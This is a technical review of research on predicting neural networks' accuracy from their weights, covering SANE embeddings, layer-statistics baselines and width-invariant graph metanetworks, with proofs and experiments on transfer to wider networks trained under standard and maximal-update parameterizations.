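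Falk and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop, but they don't test them. Embeddings that must capture many architectures may vary more, and a linear probe may be too simple to predict accuracy from them. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 may also be rarer on Hugging Face.

More importantly, Falk and colleagues refitted the probe on every zoo, using about 490 checkpoints from 70 networks with known accuracies, so the scores don't show whether a predictor would work on a new zoo without retraining. Refitting also allows far more adjustment than recalibrated R² does, since it chooses a new weight for each of the embedding's 128 numbers. None of the group's studies described here reports fitting a probe on one zoo and testing it unchanged on another, which would have shown whether it transfers.

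The high scores may also simply reflect how long each network had trained. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the networks in this ResNet-18 collection differ only in their random seed. If so, nearly all the variation in accuracy among checkpoints from epochs 1 to 25 would come from training time. The two ResNet-18 encoders predict the epoch with an R² of 0.99 or more, and the Hugging Face encoder with an R² of 0.90 to 0.97. A predictor given only the epoch would probably score well on accuracy too. Without that baseline, one can't tell whether the embeddings would help to choose between two fully trained networks.

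### New architectures and a language model

The tests on other architectures and on text concern weight generation, but they show how far the encoder and decoder transfer. Falk and colleagues generated starting weights for 25 architectures, fine-tuned them on ImageNet for five epochs and compared them with networks trained from scratch for equally long. For each architecture, the method started from the embedding of one existing network. They also trained an encoder with the same changes on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s alone.

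Averaged over the 25 architectures, the networks reached 56% accuracy with the smaller of two Hugging Face encoders, 31% with the ResNet-18 encoder and 40% when trained from scratch. On a ResNet-18, the two encoders gave similar accuracy, about 65% and 64%. On a standard vision transformer, which is very different from a ResNet-18, the ResNet-18 encoder reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 27% from scratch, while the Hugging Face encoder gave 63%. This is good evidence for training on mixed architectures, although the Hugging Face collection included many vision transformers, so its encoder had already trained on similar models.

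The number of weights in the training set again seems to matter more than their resemblance to the target. An encoder trained only on 360 ResNets (about 35 million tokens) generated ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 that had 10.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Training only on 2,000 vision transformers (about 590 million tokens) gave 31.4%, and training on the full collection (about 740 million tokens) gave 40.7%.

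To test an unseen modality, Falk and colleagues used the encoder trained on vision networks to generate starting weights for GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights. During fine-tuning on web text, the model improved faster than one with standard random starting weights. They acknowledge that some networks in the collection may have been trained on text as well as images. The method also builds new weights around the embeddings of trained networks, so part of the gain could come from those embeddings rather than from what the encoder learned about vision. The experiment tests initialization rather than prediction, and the study doesn't estimate the accuracy or loss of any language model from its weights.

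### Adding information about the dataset

A predictor that reads only a network's weights has no information about the data the network will be used on. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) trained a SANE autoencoder together with a second encoder that reads a small sample of images. A contrastive loss pulls the embedding of each network's tokens towards the embedding of its training dataset.

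The work doesn't report accuracy prediction, but two of its results bear on it. First, a network's nearest neighbours in the embedding space identified its training dataset for 77% of the networks with an ordinary SANE encoder and for 98% after the alignment. Since even an ordinary encoder captures much about the training data, a probe fitted to a zoo of networks trained on several datasets could raise its pooled score just by recognising the dataset.

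The second result is a selection test on datasets absent from training. Given a few images, the method picked the ResNet-18 whose embedding was closest. Without further training, the chosen networks averaged 26.3% accuracy, against 25.8% for an earlier retrieval method. Random guessing on the six test datasets would average about 23%, so the choice is almost no guide to accuracy on the new data. Low scores are unsurprising, because the output layer of a network trained on other classes doesn't fit the new ones. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the method averaged 55.6% and the earlier one 43.2%. A variant that aligned only the dataset encoder reached 53.9%, and its gap from the full method is within the spread of the results. Asefaw and colleagues used one architecture per zoo and say it is unclear how an embedding space should represent both dataset and architecture.

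### SANE against layer statistics

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested SANE on their own zoo of 8,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints, in which the learning rate varies by a factor of 100 and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of 10,000. Training time alone is therefore a much weaker predictor of accuracy than in zoos whose networks differ only in their seed. The test was in-distribution, with training and test networks from separate runs. They repeated the test with 10% and 50% of the training networks.

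| Predictor | τ, 10% of training networks | τ, 50% | τ, all | R², all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.604 |
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.824 | 0.837 | 0.890 |
| GMN | 0.744 | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.953 |

With all the training networks, SANE ordered about 82% of pairs correctly, against 92% for StatNN and 95% for the graph metanetwork. It also trailed StatNN at predicting how much corrupted images hurt a network's performance, with a τ of 0.632 against 0.864. SANE had an advantage in the tests with the two smaller training sets, because its encoder had still been trained on all the training networks and only the final predictor got less data.

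Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute SANE's weakness mainly to a training set about five times smaller than the one Schürholt and colleagues used. This is plausible, since ten times as many labelled networks raised SANE's τ by only 0.05, and the limit therefore seems to lie in the embeddings and not in the final predictor. The multi-zoo study also found that generation improves sharply with more training networks. But Kalogeropoulos and colleagues didn't vary the number of networks used to train the encoder, so their explanation remains untested. The Hugging Face encoder was trained on 171 billion weights but predicted accuracy worse than encoders trained on a single zoo, which suggests that quantity is not enough when the extra networks are of other kinds.

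SANE's design offers other possible explanations. Its encoder learns to reconstruct every weight, whether or not the weight is related to accuracy, while StatNN and the graph metanetwork are trained directly on accuracies. The averaging step may also discard useful information. With tokens of 288 numbers, the final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 yields 20 tokens out of about 50,000, so it contributes about 0.04% of the average. Yet in the small networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, the final layer's statistics alone predicted accuracy almost as well as the statistics of all layers. A predictor based on layer statistics gives the final layer as many inputs as any other layer.

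SANE's encoder also leaves out the running averages stored in batch normalization layers (which rescale each channel's activations), because training doesn't adjust them like ordinary weights. A ResNet's accuracy depends heavily on these averages, so a predictor without them lacks relevant information about the network. The graph metanetwork of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues includes them.

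## Making a graph predictor give the same answer at any width

A graph metanetwork (GMN) accepts networks of any width, but nothing in the designs described so far makes its predictions consistent across widths. Ma and colleagues redesigned the GMN to make them consistent. They start from the fact that networks of different widths can compute exactly the same function. Networks that do so have the same accuracy on any dataset, so a predictor should give them the same score.

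### One function at two widths

Suppose a network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with a weight of 2 into the hidden neuron and a weight of 3 out of it. It computes $3\,\sigma(2x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. If we replace the hidden neuron with two copies, each with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, the wider network computes $1.5\,\sigma(2x)+1.5\,\sigma(2x)=3\,\sigma(2x)$, which is the same function for any $\sigma$.

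The same trick works in a network of any depth. Copy every neuron of hidden layer $\ell$ $k_\ell$ times, and divide each weight by the number of copies of the neuron it comes from:

$$W^{\uparrow(\ell)}_{(i,a)(j,b)}=\frac{W^{(\ell)}_{ij}}{k_{\ell-1}},\qquad b^{\uparrow(\ell)}_{(i,a)}=b^{(\ell)}_i ,$$

where $(i,a)$ is the $a$-th copy of neuron $i$. Inputs and outputs stay single. Ma and colleagues call this duplication widening. The operation itself is older than their work, and researchers have used it to start training a wide network from a narrow one. *μpscaling small models* (2026) shows that, with suitably rescaled hyperparameters, the widened network then receives exactly the updates that the narrow one would have received.

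A standard GMN gives the two small networks different predictions. Suppose its learned message function squares each weight, and each neuron adds up the messages from the layer before. The output neuron gets $3^2=9$ in the narrow network and $1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$ in the wide one. The hidden layer causes a second discrepancy, because each hidden neuron has the value $2^2=4$, and a readout that sums over all neurons counts it once in the narrow network and twice in the wide one.

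### Three changes that cancel the copying

Ma and colleagues make three changes to the GMN:

1. Multiply each weight by the size of the incoming layer, so that the GMN reads $\overline W^{(\ell)}_{ij}=n_{\ell-1}W^{(\ell)}_{ij}$, where $n_{\ell-1}$ is the number of neurons in layer $\ell-1$. The output neuron of the wide network has two inputs, so its weights of 1.5 both become 3, the same as in the narrow network.
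2. Average the messages that reach a neuron instead of summing them.
3. At readout, average within each hidden layer separately, and list the input and output neurons one by one.

The first two changes work only together, as the value of the output neuron shows:

| Value at the output neuron | One hidden neuron | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 9 | 4.5 |
| Average of squared weights | 9 | 2.25 |
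| Sum of squared rescaled weights | 9 | 18 |
| Average of squared rescaled weights | 9 | 9 |

The third change is needed because a single average over the whole network would still depend on width. In the example, the average over the hidden and output neurons is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 for the narrow network and (4 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 5.67 for the wide one, because the hidden layer counts for more as it grows.

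With all three changes, $f(\theta^{\uparrow})=f(\theta)$ for every network $\theta$, every duplication widening $\theta^{\uparrow}$ and every setting of the GMN's own parameters. The proof is an induction over the rounds of message passing. At the start, all copies of a neuron have the same features, and all copies of an edge have the same rescaled weight. If this is true after some round, in the next round every copy receives the same average as the original neuron, and the GMN applies the same learned function to that average, so the copies still match. Ma and colleagues call a GMN with this property duplication-compatible. The property doesn't depend on training, unlike the set encoder's insensitivity to neuron order, which comes from a penalty.

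Rescaling and averaging also don't make the predictor less expressive at a fixed width, because they only multiply quantities by constants, which the learned functions can absorb. Separate averages for each layer keep more information than one overall sum.

Published designs need further adjustments. The GMN of Lim and colleagues sums messages from the previous and next layers together, but it needs to average them separately because two neighbouring layers can widen by different factors. The NG-GNN of Kofinas and colleagues combines several ways of pooling messages. It can keep the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, which don't change when every message is repeated the same number of times, but it has to drop the sum, which does change.

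### Why copies and not idle neurons

A more familiar way to widen a network is to add neurons that do nothing. *Any-dimensional equivariant neural networks* (2023) uses this kind of enlargement, called zero-padding, for models that take inputs of any size. It reports that encouraging consistency across sizes during training often improves generalization to larger inputs.

Ma and colleagues chose to copy weights rather than zero-pad them for two reasons. Zero-padding preserves a network's function only if $\sigma(0)=0$, which holds for ReLU but not for the sigmoid. More importantly, random initialization treats all the neurons in a layer alike, so training a wide network from scratch doesn't favor leaving any particular set of them inactive. Some neurons may still end up inactive, but zero-padding would require every neuron beyond the narrow width to be inactive.

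The GMN's readout can't stay unchanged under both kinds of widening. Suppose the readout for a layer of $n$ neurons is $c_n\sum_i x_i$. Adding zeros leaves the result unchanged only if $c_n$ is the same for every $n$, which gives a sum. Copying every neuron $k$ times leaves it unchanged only if $c_{kn}=c_n/k$, which gives a mean. Both conditions hold only if $c_n=0$.

### Copies with unequal weights

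The two copies of the hidden neuron can also split the outgoing weight unequally. With outgoing weights of 1 and 2, the network computes $1\,\sigma(2x)+2\,\sigma(2x)$, which is again $3\,\sigma(2x)$. The rescaled weights are 2 and 4, and the average of their squares is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, compared with 9 for an equal split. A duplication-compatible GMN can therefore give this network a different score, even though it computes the same function.

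Squaring is not the only feature with this problem. For a feature $g$ of a single weight, the average over two copies is the same for every split only if

$$\frac{g(a)+g(b)}{2}=g\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)\quad\text{for all } a,b .$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines, $g(w)=\alpha w+\beta$. Every other continuous feature changes for some split of the weight.

All copies of a neuron have the same activation, so only the total weight that a later neuron receives from them matters. The function is therefore preserved whenever

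$$\sum_{b}W^{\uparrow(\ell)}_{(i,a)(j,b)}=W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\quad\text{for every copy } a \text{ of neuron } i ,$$

with the biases copied as before. Each weight of the narrow network becomes a block of weights in the wide one, and every row of the block must add up to the original weight. Ma and colleagues call these block-wise widenings. They prove that no other choice of weights makes every hidden neuron of the wide network a copy of a narrow one in this way. One extreme case places several separate copies of the whole narrow network side by side and recombines them at the output.

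A GMN that ignores such splits needs messages that are linear in the weight. Ma and colleagues use the message $\overline W_{ij}\,A\,h_j$, where $h_j$ holds the features of the sending neuron and $A$ is a learned matrix. Averaging these messages gives

$$\frac{1}{n_{\ell-1}}\sum_j \overline W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,A\,h_j=\sum_j W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\,A\,h_j .$$

The rescaling and the averaging cancel, leaving ordinary multiplication by the weight matrix. In the example, the output neuron receives $3Ah$ whether the input comes from the single hidden neuron, the equal copies ($1.5Ah+1.5Ah$) or the unequal copies ($1Ah+2Ah$).

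This is the matrix-product GMN. It has no learned edge features and uses the weights only in multiplication. Its learned nonlinear functions act on neuron features after the multiplication. The input network processes its activations in much the same way, so the metanetwork in effect passes learned features, rather than images, through that network's layers.

The invariance to every block-wise widening holds only for the forward version, in which messages travel in the direction of computation. Going backwards, the two hidden neurons with outgoing weights 1 and 2 receive $2Ah$ and $4Ah$ from the output, whereas the single neuron in the narrow network receives $3Ah$. The next nonlinear step can turn this difference into a different prediction. The bidirectional version is invariant only if the columns of each block are balanced too:

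$$\sum_a W^{\uparrow(\ell)}_{(i,a)(j,b)}=\frac{k_\ell}{k_{\ell-1}}\,W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\quad\text{for every copy } b \text{ of neuron } j .$$

In the example both columns would have to sum to 1.5, but they sum to 1 and 2.

### From equal functions to similar ones

A wide network trained separately will at best be close to a widened version of some narrow network, so the predictor must also give similar predictions for the two. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this for models that accept inputs of any size, such as sets and graphs. The theory rests on two properties.

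The first property is compatibility. If $\varphi$ enlarges an input from size $n$ to size $N$, a compatible model satisfies $f_N(\varphi(x))=f_n(x)$. For example, the mean of a list is compatible with repeating every element, but the sum is not. A compatible model amounts to a single function on one space containing inputs of all sizes. The second property is that this function is continuous, so nearby inputs get nearby outputs even if their sizes differ. Levin and colleagues call a model with both properties transferable. According to *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026), the name reflects the result that such a model can learn from small inputs and generalize to larger ones.

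Continuity depends on how one measures distance. To compare two networks of different widths, one can widen both to a common width and take a norm of the difference, provided that widening leaves the norm unchanged. Ma and colleagues consider two such norms:

$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{\text{op}}=\sum_{\ell}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\ell-1}}{n_\ell}}\,\lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert+\frac{\lVert b^{(\ell)}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\right),$$

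$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{1}=\sum_{\ell}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\,\lvert\overline W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\rvert+\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\lvert b^{(\ell)}_i\rvert\right).$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. The first norm measures how much a layer can stretch its input, and the second measures the average size of individual weights and biases. In the first example, both norms equal 5 whether the network has the single hidden neuron or its two equal copies.

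The spectral norm is the right one for functions. If the activation function is Lipschitz (its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input), then for networks with $\lVert\theta\rVert_{\text{op}}\le R$ and inputs from a bounded region,

$$\max_x\,\lvert F_\theta(x)-F_{\tilde\theta}(x)\rvert\le L_R\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_{\text{op}} ,$$

where $F_\theta$ is the function that the network computes and $L_R$ is the same at every width. The average norm gives no such guarantee. Take a layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons in which all weights and biases are zero, except that one neuron has a bias of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. The network outputs 1 for every input. Its average norm is only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so by that measure it almost coincides with the all-zero network, which outputs 0. Its spectral norm is 2.

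The duplication-compatible GMN is continuous in the average norm but can be discontinuous in the spectral norm. Ma and colleagues prove the discontinuity with two hidden layers of $n$ neurons whose rescaled connecting weights form a Hadamard matrix (every entry is 1 or −1 and the rows are orthogonal). All other weights and biases are zero. The signs largely cancel when the matrix multiplies a vector, so the spectral norm is $1/\sqrt n$ and shrinks towards zero as the layers widen. But a duplication-compatible GMN can learn to average the absolute values of the rescaled weights. That average is 1 at every width and 0 for the all-zero network, so the prediction does not approach the one for the all-zero network, even though the weights approach zero in the spectral norm. This requires at least two hidden layers, because with only one, a small spectral norm forces the average norm to be small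 as well.

The matrix-product GMN is continuous in the spectral norm. If its learned functions are Lipschitz, then for networks with norm at most $R$,

$$\lvert f(\theta)-f(\tilde\theta)\rvert\le C_R\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_{\text{op}} ,$$

with $C_R$ again independent of width. The reason is that the spectral norm bounds the effect of a matrix product. If $X$ has one row of features for each neuron in layer $\ell-1$, and $\lVert X\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

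$$\frac{\lVert W^{(\ell)}X\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\le\sqrt{\frac{n_{\ell-1}}{n_\ell}}\,\lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert\cdot\frac{\lVert X\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}}} .$$

A small change in the weights therefore causes a limited change in the features in each round. The constant in the proof grows with $R$ and the number of rounds, so the guarantee may be loose for networks with large weights.

The guarantee also covers only networks whose weights are close, so it falls short of the ideal that similar functions should get similar predictions. The equal and unequal versions of the two-neuron network compute the same function, yet they are a distance of 1 apart in the spectral norm. The forward matrix-product GMN scores them alike only because it is compatible with block-wise widening. Neither the guarantee nor this compatibility covers two networks that compute nearly the same function in quite different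 ways.

The argument also assumes that the target varies smoothly with the function. Test accuracy doesn't quite, because a tiny change in a network's output scores can flip its answer on an image whose top scores are nearly tied. Each flip changes accuracy very little in a large test set, so this is probably a minor problem for networks that have learned something.

### What the matrix product gives up

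The matrix-product GMN is a restricted version of the duplication-compatible one. The forward version can't distinguish between two networks of the same width if one has outgoing weights of 1.5 and 1.5 and the other has 1 and 2. It therefore can't compute a layer's average squared weight, even at a single fixed width. Like the squared weight, the variance and quantiles that make up a layer-statistics predictor are nonlinear features of single weights.

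This is harmless if the target depends only on the function the input network computes, as accuracy on a fixed dataset does. It could matter for transfer to new datasets, where a predictor presumably relies on traces of training in the weights as well as the function. Ma and colleagues change only the width between training and test, so their results don't show whether it does.

They observed no loss of performance from the restriction at the training width. There is still no theory of what the matrix-product GMN can and can't represent. Dayan and colleagues' results on the expressive power of metanetworks apply to input networks of a fixed width, and no equivalent results exist for inputs of arbitrary width.

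The restriction also rules out the bidirectional version of ScaleGMN, a design by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues that is unaffected by the order of neurons or by positive rescaling of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Its backward messages need the reciprocal of each weight, which multiplying by the weight matrix can't produce. The forward version does have a matrix-product form.

Ma and colleagues note that one can also change a network's depth without changing its function, but they don't know whether comparably simple modifications would make a GMN invariant to such changes.

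### Numerical checks

Ma and colleagues first checked the propositions on untrained GMNs, since the invariances should hold for any parameters. They widened five fully connected networks and three small convolutional ones by duplication and recorded the largest difference in the GMN's output, counting anything below $10^{-6}$ as rounding error. With all three changes, the largest difference was $3\times10^{-7}$. Leaving out the rescaling raised it to between 0.0004 and 0.01, depending on the design and the type of input network. Summing messages instead of averaging them gave 0.013 to 0.67, and summing at readout gave 0.011 to 0.18.

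The next check used uneven widenings. The table gives the largest change in output for GMNs that read fully connected networks.

| Widening | Matrix-product, forward | Matrix-product, bidirectional | Duplication-compatible, forward | Duplication-compatible, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal copies | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ |
| Unequal, rows and columns balanced | below $10^{-6}$ | below $10^{-6}$ | 0.009 | 0.020 |
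| Unequal, only rows balanced | below $10^{-6}$ | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

The pattern exactly matches what the propositions predict. The sizes of the failures are less informative, because an untrained GMN's output has no natural scale.

To test continuity, the group used the matrix of plus and minus ones. As the width rose from 16 to 256, the matrix's spectral norm fell from 0.25 to 0.0625. The gap between the matrix-product GMN's outputs for this matrix and for the all-zero network halved each time the width doubled, falling from 0.0021 to 0.00013. For the duplication-compatible GMN, the gap stayed at about 0.005.

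The last check used GMNs trained on two tasks. In the first, each input network stores one image, and the GMN predicts the image's class. The group trained on 51,000 networks of width 24 for handwritten digits and 56,000 of width 32 for clothing. The second task was accuracy prediction, with 8,000 convolutional networks of 16 channels for CIFAR-10 and another 8,000 for SVHN. The group chose the learning rate and checkpoint using only validation networks of the training width. They then widened 1,000 held-out networks of that width by hand and tested the GMNs on them. Each widened network kept its original label because its function had not changed.

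On networks widened by duplication, the duplication-compatible and matrix-product GMNs scored exactly as they had at the training width, however wide the copies, while the unmodified GMNs got sharply worse. On networks widened with unequal blocks, only the forward matrix-product GMNs kept their scores. All the others, including the bidirectional matrix-product version, got sharply worse.

The constant scores follow from the propositions, so they mainly confirm that the code is correct. The failures are more informative, because an unmodified GMN that predicts well at 16 channels stops doing so when the same functions are represented with more channels. Part of the drop that earlier studies found on wider networks may therefore have come from the metanetwork's design rather than from any real difference between narrow and wide networks.

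## Trained on narrow networks, tested on networks up to 42 times wider

A widened copy is an artificial test case, because a wide network normally starts from its own random weights and need not become a copy of a narrow one during training. So for their main experiment, Ma and colleagues trained new networks at every width. Their best predictors scored almost as well on networks 32 to 42 times wider than the ones they were trained on, but only if the wide networks followed a particular rule for scaling up the training recipe.

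### Two rules for training a wider network

Widening a network raises the question of how to change its starting weights and learning rates. The standard parameterization (SP), the default in common software, sets the variance of each starting weight to one over the number of inputs to its layer and keeps the learning rate fixed. Yang and Hu (2020) showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, as width grows, a network under SP cannot keep learning features without its outputs blowing up. They proposed the maximal-update parameterization (μP), under which a training step changes the activations by about the same amount at every width.

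The table gives the scaling with width, up to constant factors, where $n_{in}$ and $n_{out}$ are a layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. Under SP, none of the learning rates change with width.

| Weights | Starting variance, SP | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, μP, plain gradient descent | Learning rate, μP, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | $1/n_{in}$ | $1/n_{in}$ | $n_{out}$ | constant |
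| Hidden weights | $1/n_{in}$ | $1/n_{in}$ | constant | $1/n_{in}$ |
| Output weights | $1/n_{in}$ | $1/n_{in}^2$ | $1/n_{in}$ | $1/n_{in}$ |

A tiny network shows why this matters. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, take $f(x)=V^{\top}Ux$, with one input, one output, $n$ hidden neurons and no activation function. Under SP, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 turns $V$ into $V+\theta U$ and $U$ into $U+\theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and the error. The network now multiplies $x$ by

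$$(1+\theta^2)\,V^{\top}U+\theta\,\big(U^{\top}U+V^{\top}V\big).$$

$U^{\top}U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. With $\theta=0.1$, the second term is about 1.7 at width 16 and about 51 at width 512. Under μP, $V$ starts with variance $1/n^2$, and the learning rates are $1/n$ for $V$ and $n$ for $U$. The second term becomes $\theta\,\big(U^{\top}U/n+n\,V^{\top}V\big)$, which is about 0.2 at both widths.

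Under SP, people compensate by lowering the learning rate for wider networks. When Yang and colleagues widened a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best learning rate under SP changed by roughly a factor of ten. Under μP, the same learning rate was best at widths of 128 and 8,192.

Networks of different widths trained under μP have more in common than their best learning rate. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-5m, a dataset of five million small images. From about 128 channels upwards, the networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave similar outputs for individual test images. Harder tasks needed more width, about 512 channels for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. On these tasks, the narrower networks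 matched the wider ones early in training and then fell behind.

μP does not constrain any single width. Its constant factors are free, so one can choose them to make μP and SP identical at one base width. Ma and colleagues used the predictors' training width as the base. The predictors therefore learned from the same kind of networks in both cases, and only the wider test networks differed.

### The networks

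For accuracy prediction, the group trained classifiers with the Small CNN Zoo's design on greyscale CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. For each dataset, the group trained the predictors on 8,000 networks with 16 channels per layer and tested them on 1,000 networks at each of ten widths from 16 to 512 channels. A 512-channel network has about 4.7 million weights, roughly 950 times as many as a 16-channel one. In the earlier accuracy-prediction test by Lim and colleagues, the test networks were at most twice as wide as the training networks.

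Every network had its own randomly drawn learning rate (0.00005 to 0.05), scale of starting weights, weight decay, dropout rate (the share of neurons randomly switched off during training), share of the training data (10% to 100%) and number of training epochs (5, 10 or 20). The ranges were the same at every width.

The figure of 42 comes from the image task, in which each input network stores one image and the predictor has to identify what the image shows. The training networks were 24 neurons wide for handwritten digits and 32 for clothing, and the test networks were up to 1,024 wide. Each image appeared at only one width, so a predictor could not succeed by recognising an image from its training set.

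The group retuned the learning rate of the SP image networks at every width, lowering it from 0.01 at the training width to 0.0005 for digits and 0.001 for clothing at width 1,024. Under μP, one learning-rate search at the training width was enough.

Even with retuning, 19.5% of SP networks of width 1,024 failed the group's standard for a faithful clothing image, compared with 2.7% under μP and 5.9% of SP networks at the training width. Worse input networks could therefore explain part of a predictor's decline under SP. This explanation is weaker for digits. SP networks of width 1,024 reproduced digit images about as well as those of width 24 (29.5 decibels against 30.2, where higher is better), although their failure rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that poor inputs cannot account for all of the drop.

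### Accuracy drifts with width

Wider classifiers tend to be more accurate, and a predictor trained only on 16-channel networks has no examples of this trend. The table gives the change in median test accuracy relative to 16 channels, and the share of 512-channel networks whose accuracies fall within the central 98% range of the 16-channel accuracies.

| Dataset and rule | 32 channels | 128 channels | 512 channels | Share within the range, 512 channels |
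|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SP | +0.031 | +0.112 | +0.154 | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, μP | +0.022 | +0.053 | +0.062 | 86.4% |
| SVHN, SP | 0.000 | +0.130 | +0.197 | 70.0% |
| SVHN, μP | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.002 | 84.7% |

Under SP, about a third of the widest networks have accuracies outside the range that covers nearly all the narrow ones. This is probably because a given learning rate has a stronger effect in a wider SP network, as in the tiny example. A learning rate that is too low at 16 channels may therefore be high enough at 512.

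The drift is smaller under μP. On CIFAR-10, the median rises by 0.053 up to 128 channels and by only another 0.009 up to 512. This suggests that training the predictor on somewhat wider networks, say 64 or 128 channels, would greatly reduce the drift, though building the training zoo would take more compute.

The zeros for SVHN mean that the median doesn't change to three decimal places, probably because the networks at the median never learned and give the same answer for every image. If so, about half or more of the narrow SVHN networks failed to learn, and much of any τ on this zoo comes from separating them from working networks, as it probably did on the original Small CNN Zoo.

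Ma and colleagues suggest that an accurate wide network may compute much the same function as some narrow network with different hyperparameters. A predictor that recognises this function could still give the right accuracy despite the drift.

### Scores and a baseline that ignores the wide weights

Because of the drift, no single score is enough, so the group reports τ, R², recalibrated R² and mean absolute error. The mean absolute error is in units of accuracy and does not depend on how varied the test networks are.

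They also measured how well someone could rank the wide networks without reading their weights. They drew 200 hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each setting at every width, and computed τ between the accuracies at 16 channels and those at each larger width. This is the score of someone who assumes that the settings that worked best for narrow networks will also work best for wide ones.

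Unterthiner and colleagues didn't include a control of this kind when they tested transfer between datasets. Ma and colleagues plot theirs next to the predictors' τ but don't discuss how much the predictors improve on it. The control should be hardest to beat under μP, which is designed so that hyperparameters that work well at one width also work well at another. Because a predictor can also pick up traces of the recipe from the weights, a high τ under μP is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has learned more than which recipes work.

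The image task avoids this problem because all networks of the same width follow the same recipe, whatever image they store. The recipe therefore gives no clue to what the image shows.

### What transferred

Ma and colleagues compared an unmodified graph metanetwork (GMN) with duplication-compatible and matrix-product versions, which they built to give widened copies of a network the same score. They used four base designs, but numerical problems ruled out the bidirectional ScaleGMN for accuracy prediction.

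The same pattern appeared on all four datasets. The duplication-compatible version transferred better than the unmodified one, and the matrix-product version did better still. Every version did much better on wide networks trained under μP than on those trained under SP. When the matrix-product version was combined with μP, the scores stayed almost constant from the training width to the largest width, but they declined visibly if either was missing.

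The scores at 512 channels show what the first modification achieves. On CIFAR-10 networks trained under μP, the forward ScaleGMN, a GMN that also ignores positive rescaling of neurons, gave these results:

| Version | τ | R² | Recalibrated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.761 | −1.450 | 0.682 |
| Duplication-compatible | 0.756 | 0.714 | barely changed |

Both versions order about 88% of pairs correctly, but the modification cuts the total squared error of the predicted accuracies by a factor of more than eight. This matters if the predicted accuracy itself has to be right, although the unmodified predictor would have done just as well for picking the best of fifty networks of the same width.

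If a predictor's error grows with width, this probably also matters for choosing among networks of different widths. The predictor can still rank the 512-channel networks correctly among themselves but place the whole group too high or too low against the 128-channel ones. Ma and colleagues calculate every score within one width, so they don't test comparisons across widths.

Under SP, both the unmodified forward GMN and its duplication-compatible version did badly on all four criteria. They predicted both the values and the ranking poorly, so shifting and rescaling the predictions would not have fixed them. The matrix-product version did better than the other two, but its scores fell as the networks got wider.

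*μLO* similarly reports that learned optimisers, which are networks that train other networks, generalize substantially better to wider networks when their own training uses μP instead of SP.

### Why the scores stay flat

Ma and colleagues also prove two theorems about this. Suppose a predictor $f$ learns from networks of width $n$, and let $\mathcal R_m(f)$ be its average error on networks of width $m$. The size-generalization gap is

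$$\sup_{m\ge n}\,\lvert\mathcal R_n(f)-\mathcal R_m(f)\rvert ,$$

the largest difference between its error at the training width and at any greater width. Both theorems state that, under μP, this gap shrinks to zero as the training width $n$ grows.

One theorem is for fully connected networks with a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron is described by its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, with the weights rescaled by the size of the layer they come from. Under μP, the $n$ hidden neurons of a newly initialized network are independent draws from a distribution that is the same at every width. μP's learning rates approximately preserve this during training, so trained networks of different widths resemble samples of different sizes from one population. A predictor that varies smoothly with the weights must therefore give them similar predictions. The theorem holds for both modified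 GMNs and for any target that varies smoothly with the input network's function.

Under SP, the scale of the rescaled output weights depends on width even before training starts. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt n$, which is 4 for 16 neurons and about 23 for 512. If μP matches SP at 16 neurons, the standard deviation under μP is 4 at every width. A predictor that takes rescaled weights as input and is trained on narrow SP networks therefore receives much larger values from wide ones than are typical of its training set. It won't necessarily fail, but nothing in its design controls what it predicts for such values.

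The argument fails with two or more hidden layers. Copying the neurons turns an $n\times n$ hidden weight matrix into a $2n\times 2n$ matrix of rank at most $n$. A random $2n\times 2n$ matrix has more than $n$ singular values above some fixed positive constant. The two matrices therefore stay at least a fixed distance apart at any width. Nobody knows whether training closes this distance.

For deeper networks, Ma and colleagues follow the computation instead of comparing weights, an idea they credit to generative AI. The matrix-product GMN uses the weight matrices only to multiply vectors, as training does, so training a network, reading its weights and scoring the prediction form one long computation. Tensor Programs, the theory from which μP came, shows that the result of such a computation converges to a fixed value as the width grows. The theorem holds for any fixed depth, but only for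 the matrix-product GMN.

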